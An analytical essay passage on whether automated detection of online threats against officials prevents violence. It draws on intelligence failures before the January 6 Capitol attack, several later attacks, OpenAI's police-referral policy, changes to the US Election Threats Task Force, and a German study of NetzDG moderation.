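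Platforms should account for both effects when they set a flagging threshold. In the earlier example, a platform that considered a wrongful deletion four times as bad as leaving a threat up would delete posts only when the probability of a threat was above 0.8. If each wrongful deletion also discourages other people from speaking, it might be twice as bad, and the threshold would rise to 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. But if each threat left up silences its target and some onlookers, that might be twice as bad too, and the threshold would return to 0.8. Someone who counts only one of these effects will move the threshold in the direction they already favour.

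Closing accounts raises the same conflict. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time. It upheld the ban because the account had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist, but it had concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, it also questioned how effectively Meta responds to such threats. The journalist had to use her connections inside the company to get the posts reviewed, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation, but a county clerk is unlikely to have such connections.

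## Whether detecting threats prevents violence

Flagging a threat prevents violence only if several things happen in order. Someone who means to attack has to give a warning where others can see it, a person or program has to find it, and somebody has to judge it serious. The warning then has to reach an organisation that can act, and the action has to stop the attack. If the stranger who offered to come by the county clerk's house did mean to hurt her, a classifier could find his reply and help someone judge it, but the other steps would depend on people.

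The chance of preventing an attack is the product of the chances at each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(prevented) = P(visible warning) × P(found) × P(judged serious) × P(passed on) × P(action works)

Suppose, with invented figures, that preventing an attack takes five steps and each succeeds four times in five. The chance of prevention is then 0.33, and a detector that never missed a warning would raise it to 0.41. If people take only one in ten of the warnings they see seriously, the chance falls to about 0.04, and the same detector would raise it to about 0.05. The US Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 looks much more like the second case.

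### What analysts saw before the Capitol attack

Rioters broke into the Capitol on January 6, 2021, while Congress met to certify the 2020 presidential election. In the weeks before, staff at the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) searched public posts for threats. The department's inspector general examined their work in *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022).

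On 29 December, I&A's counterterrorism analysts urgently asked these staff, known as collectors, to look for threats connected with 6 January. Seven did, and five of them recorded posts about bringing weapons and targeting police and the Capitol. DHS OIG found no evidence that any of the five used these posts to draft a report for other agencies. On 2 January, one collector found people sharing a map of the building's entrances and exits. "I feel like people are actually going to try and hurt politicians," he wrote to a colleague, who agreed. They discussed whether they would have to work extra hours, but not whether to issue a warning. Later that night, two collectors discussed posts about hanging Democrats, and one joked that this would take a lot of rope in Washington.

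Two days later, a collector and others on her shift agreed that posts about armed people and threats to police were serious enough to report. Her shift was nearly over, so she emailed screenshots to the next two shifts, whose collectors decided the posts were hyperbole.

I&A published only one report, on 8 January, two days after the breach. A collector had drafted it on the morning of 5 January, about someone who had come to the Washington area and was looking for a place where armed people could park. A colleague rejected it as hyperbolic. The department's lawyers cleared it in writing just after midnight, but supervisors did not ask for the remaining approval until 5:22 p.m. on 6 January, three hours after the breach.

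The FBI also received warnings, including a tip in December that the Proud Boys, a far-right group, planned "to literally kill people" in Washington, according to a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023). The bureau issued only two documents about 6 January, both from field offices outside Washington the evening before. Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence failures, told Just Security he was surprised by "the sheer volume of warnings that were in the system".

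### Why collectors called the posts hyperbole

I&A's rules let collectors report a post if it contained a true threat or incitement "and not hyperbole", added to what the office knew about a known threat actor, or showed a risk of violence in a heightened threat environment. The rules defined a true threat in almost the same words the Supreme Court used in *Black*.

Collectors generally considered only the first ground. They called the posts hyperbole because they didn't believe anyone could storm the Capitol. But people can sincerely intend something that an analyst considers impossible. Even exaggerated posts might have qualified under the other two grounds, since the Proud Boys were a known threat actor and I&A had issued more than 15 warnings about domestic extremists. However, a senior official told DHS OIG that the collectors were not working under heightened-threat rules at the time.

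Inexperience was one reason for these mistakes. Of the 21 collectors, 16 had been in the job for less than a year. They trained mostly by working beside colleagues, and two team members had put together the only formal course within a few weeks.

Collectors also held back for fear of reporting material they shouldn't. In the summer of 2020, Congress and the press had criticised I&A for compiling intelligence on journalists and non-violent protesters in Portland, Oregon. A manager reviewed 366 reports from that summer and concluded that 22 should not have gone out. Of 24 members of the collection team, 22 told DHS OIG that this scrutiny affected how they handled 6 January. New managers also wanted reports only when collectors were confident that a threat was real. "There are threats," one collector wrote on 3 January, but "our threshold is just very high now."

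Collectors raised their threshold for reporting because they had seen colleagues rebuked for reporting too much, while the harm from a missed warning would fall mainly on other people. Platforms likewise raise their threshold for removing posts when wrongful removals have more serious consequences.

The FBI made similar mistakes. A senior intelligence official in its Washington office confused the standard for investigating a tip with the lower standard for passing it on. Other employees failed to log tips they did not consider credible, although FBI policy required them to log every tip. The bureau also expected fights between protesters and counter-protesters, like those at earlier demonstrations, and paid too little attention to the danger to Congress.

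### What a better detector would have changed

A better classifier would mostly have shown the collectors posts they had already seen. If its developers had trained it on the collectors' decisions, it would also have learned to classify talk of storming the Capitol as hyperbole.

The FBI's contract for a program that searched social media ended on 31 December, and officials complained that changing suppliers just before the attack weakened their monitoring. They may have missed posts as a result. But the Senate committee concluded that the agencies already had enough intelligence and failed to assess and share it.

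A program could have been more useful for considering the posts together. The FBI dismissed each threat as not credible in isolation, and that can be reasonable for every post but wrong for the whole set. If 200 posts each have a 1% chance of being serious, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is serious is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The assumption that posts are independent evidence is doubtful, because people repeat slogans and copy each other's jokes. If 200 posts repeat one joke, they are hardly stronger evidence than a single post. Analysts therefore also need evidence from outside the posts, such as travel plans or earlier violence.

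I&A's counterterrorism analysts had such evidence. They used a checklist of eight signs that a protest might turn violent, including calls to bring weapons and threats against prominent people. For Portland in September 2020, they found five signs, fully or partly, and shared the result with state and local agencies. For Washington, I&A's leaders ordered the analysis on 4 January, six days after their own analysts asked for urgent information. The counterterrorism analysts found seven signs, but briefed only their own leaders and the department's deputy secretary, on the morning of the attack. CBS News reported that leaders later said there "was not enough time" to issue a bulletin.

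Collectors can fairly object that the reviewers already knew the outcome. Two collectors said threats like these were common online, and most presumably came to nothing. To judge how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused, the reviewers would need to know how many other events drew similar posts and passed without violence. Still, two earlier protests in Washington over the election had ended with arrests for assault and weapons offences. A general warning to the Capitol Police, based on the posts as a group, would have had little downside and needn't have named anyone.

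It is uncertain whether the police would have used the information well. Officials disagreed about which agency was in charge, and in at least one case I&A assumed that the Capitol Police were getting the information from someone else. At 2:58 p.m., with the Capitol already locked down, I&A analysts noted online calls for more violence but thought they had "no credible information to pass on".

### Other attacks and an interruption

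Attackers don't always leave their warnings where a platform can find them. In September 2024, Ryan Routh hid with a rifle beside Donald Trump's golf course in Florida until a Secret Service agent spotted him. In a book he self-published the year before, Routh had told Iran that it was free to assassinate Trump. Prosecutors said that months before his arrest he had also left a box at the home of an acquaintance, who opened it only after the arrest and found a letter about a failed attempt to assassinate Trump. A classifier might have flagged the sentence in the book, which many readers would have taken for a rhetorical outburst, but no software could have read the letter in the unopened box.

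In June 2025 a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and wounded another legislator and his wife. Prosecutors said the man they charged had written the names of dozens of officials in notebooks. Such lists are strong evidence of planning, but only someone who saw the notebooks could have reported them.

Other warnings are public. While checking posts by hand, Doctor and colleagues found a death threat against both Biden and Trump that was still online even though it had led to a shootout with law enforcement. They don't explain how the police learned of the threat or whether the writer had begun planning an attack.

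A clearer interruption came in October 2025, when relatives of a Georgia man told their local police that he was saying on social media he would shoot up Atlanta's airport. The local police warned police in Atlanta, who arrested him inside the terminal and found a rifle in his truck outside. The target wasn't political, and nobody can know whether he would have fired. But his threat was visible, people who knew him took it seriously, and their report reached officers who could stop him within minutes.

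Arrests are a poor measure of prevented attacks. Doctor and colleagues counted 71 threats against US public officials and other public figures that led to arrests between March and October 2025. Since most people who make threats never attack anyone, most of these arrests probably didn't prevent an attack. The arrests may still have deterred other people or made the targets feel safer.

### Who receives a flag

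Social media companies usually handle flagged posts internally, using software or moderators. US law allows a company to give police a user's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't generally require it to report threats. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to report suspected crimes that endanger someone's life or safety. A stranger's joke about helping to count ballots would probably not meet either standard on its wording alone.

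AI companies may learn about a plan that its author has never posted publicly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that its reviewers may refer users to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025 it had banned a Canadian user after its systems flagged the account for violent content, but it had decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for a referral. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since said that it would refer such a case. Requiring an imminent threat protects people who write violent fiction or vent their anger, but it also excludes many plans still months away.

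Public officials report threats to different agencies depending on who is threatened. The Capitol Police investigate threats against members of Congress, while a county clerk would normally call the local police or sheriff. The FBI asks people who know of threats to election workers to contact their local field office or submit a tip online.

Election offices also need to hear about threats made to other offices. The Brennan Center (2026) told a congressional hearing that threats rarely affect only one county, and described a national network that had let election officials see patterns across the country. If a stranger sends the same offer of "help" to a dozen clerks, each may dismiss it as a bad joke, and only someone who sees all twelve messages can notice the pattern.

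### The Election Threats Task Force in 2026

For several years, reports of threats to election workers also went to the Justice Department's Election Threats Task Force. The department's archived page about the task force, *Election Threats*, was last updated in May 2025 and lists 20 cases, of which 18 concern threats and two concern shootings. The brief descriptions don't mention a threat before either shooting, and they don't indicate that any of the 18 arrests for threats interrupted an attack. One man received three and a half years in prison after he suggested a "mass shooting of poll workers" and threatened two Arizona officials and their children.

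The task force now appears to be dormant. Raw Story's *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections* (2026) relays an investigation that The Guardian published on 1 October. Nikki Fisher, a former election security chief in Oregon, said that the task force "appears to be defunct in practice" and that no new cases had followed. When The Guardian asked about its status, the Justice Department did not answer directly but pointed to nine press releases about foreign nationals charged with election fraud and identity theft.

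These reports don't include any announcement by the department that it closed the task force, but other changes support Fisher's account. *The Justice Department Hasn’t Taken Its Usual Steps to Protect the 2026 Election* (Pagliery, 2026) reports that by June the department had fired most of the lawyers in the Public Integrity Section, which led the task force. It had also cancelled election training for prosecutors and FBI agents. In April, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that the department had restricted state officials' access to threat briefings and dropped the central command post it usually ran around election day.

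In June, the department gave a more relevant answer, saying that election officers in US attorneys' offices would handle complaints, including those about threats of violence, according to The Standing's *DOJ dismantles federal election-integrity safeguards ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026). Federal prosecutors have also continued to pursue some threats against officials, as in the case of the Oklahoma City man accused of mailing white powder. So a clerk can still report a threat to federal authorities, but it's much less clear whether anyone will compare her report with those from other states.

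### Evidence from Germany on removing posts

Platforms can also try to prevent violence by removing posts, without identifying any particular attacker. The most direct evidence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG. From January 2018, large social media companies could be fined up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first measured how the toxicity of tweets about refugees changed after the law took effect. Average toxicity fell by 19% among users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The researchers could collect only tweets that remained online, so part of the fall reflects removals and part probably reflects users toning down their posts.

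To study violence, they compared towns where the AfD had many Facebook followers with towns where it had few. If online hate contributed to attacks, the law should have reduced them more in the first group. After the law, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% more for each standard deviation in the number of AfD followers per head. This effect is small, since a German foundation recorded about 2,000 such incidents a year between 2016 and 2020, and a 1% reduction across the whole country would be about 20 a year.

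A second method produced a larger figure. The researchers combined data from 21 other countries to estimate how many hate crimes of all kinds Germany would have had without the law. The actual number was lower by 0.03 per 10,000 inhabitants, or roughly 250 a year. This estimate depends on a single country's experience, so another change in Germany around the same time could account for some of the difference. To test for this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if other countries had passed the law. They also found that trends before the law were similar in towns with many and few AfD followers. These checks make the results more credible, but neither can rule out every other cause.

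Anti-refugee attacks by several people fell twice as much as those by one person, while social media users' attitudes to refugees did not improve. This suggests that the law mainly made it harder for people to organise violence together. If so, removing posts may do more to prevent attacks by groups than attacks by people planning alone.

The study is good evidence that moderation can reduce some violence, but it doesn't show that automated threat detection does. The incidents were attacks on refugees, not officials, and the law covered a much broader range of hateful content than threats. The law also relied on platforms responding to users' reports, which usually requires people to review posts. Jiménez Durán and colleagues add that a full assessment would have to include possible harm to free speech, which they couldn't measure well.

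Removing a post can also hide a warning. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, so that moderation distorts public debate less. That could work for insults, but softening a threat could make it harder for the writer's family to realise that something is wrong. A platform that removes or rewrites a serious threat should therefore keep the original and decide whether to report it.

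### Broad screening and reports from people who know the speaker

People who favour broad screening can point out that reports depend on luck. An attacker may live alone, or his friends may agree with him or be afraid of him. Strangers can also organise violence together in public, as some did before the Capitol attack, without any relative knowing the whole plan. A program can search far more posts than people can, and it can be useful without identifying anyone, for example by showing that talk of bringing weapons to one building is rising.

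Doctor and colleagues suggest that police use predictable surges in violent rhetoric to decide when officials need more protection. This seems sensible after a controversial event, but some surges follow an attack, and those may be more useful for guarding against retaliation than for predicting the first attack.

The Secret Service's study of attackers suggests that people who know the speaker often have information a platform lacks. A brother can often tell whether a remark is typical of the speaker's humour, and may know that the speaker has just bought a rifle. Relying on reports from such people also means that the authorities examine fewer harmless posts, which matters after I&A's experience in Portland.

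The case for relying on reports is stronger when the goal is to find an individual attacker, because the person reporting can supply the evidence that separates a threat from a joke. Screening is more useful for events and for public messages aimed at an official, where the volume of posts is informative. Both methods depend on someone acting on the result. The person who warned the FBI about the Proud Boys in December 2020 ended the tip with "Please please take this tip seriously and investigate further."
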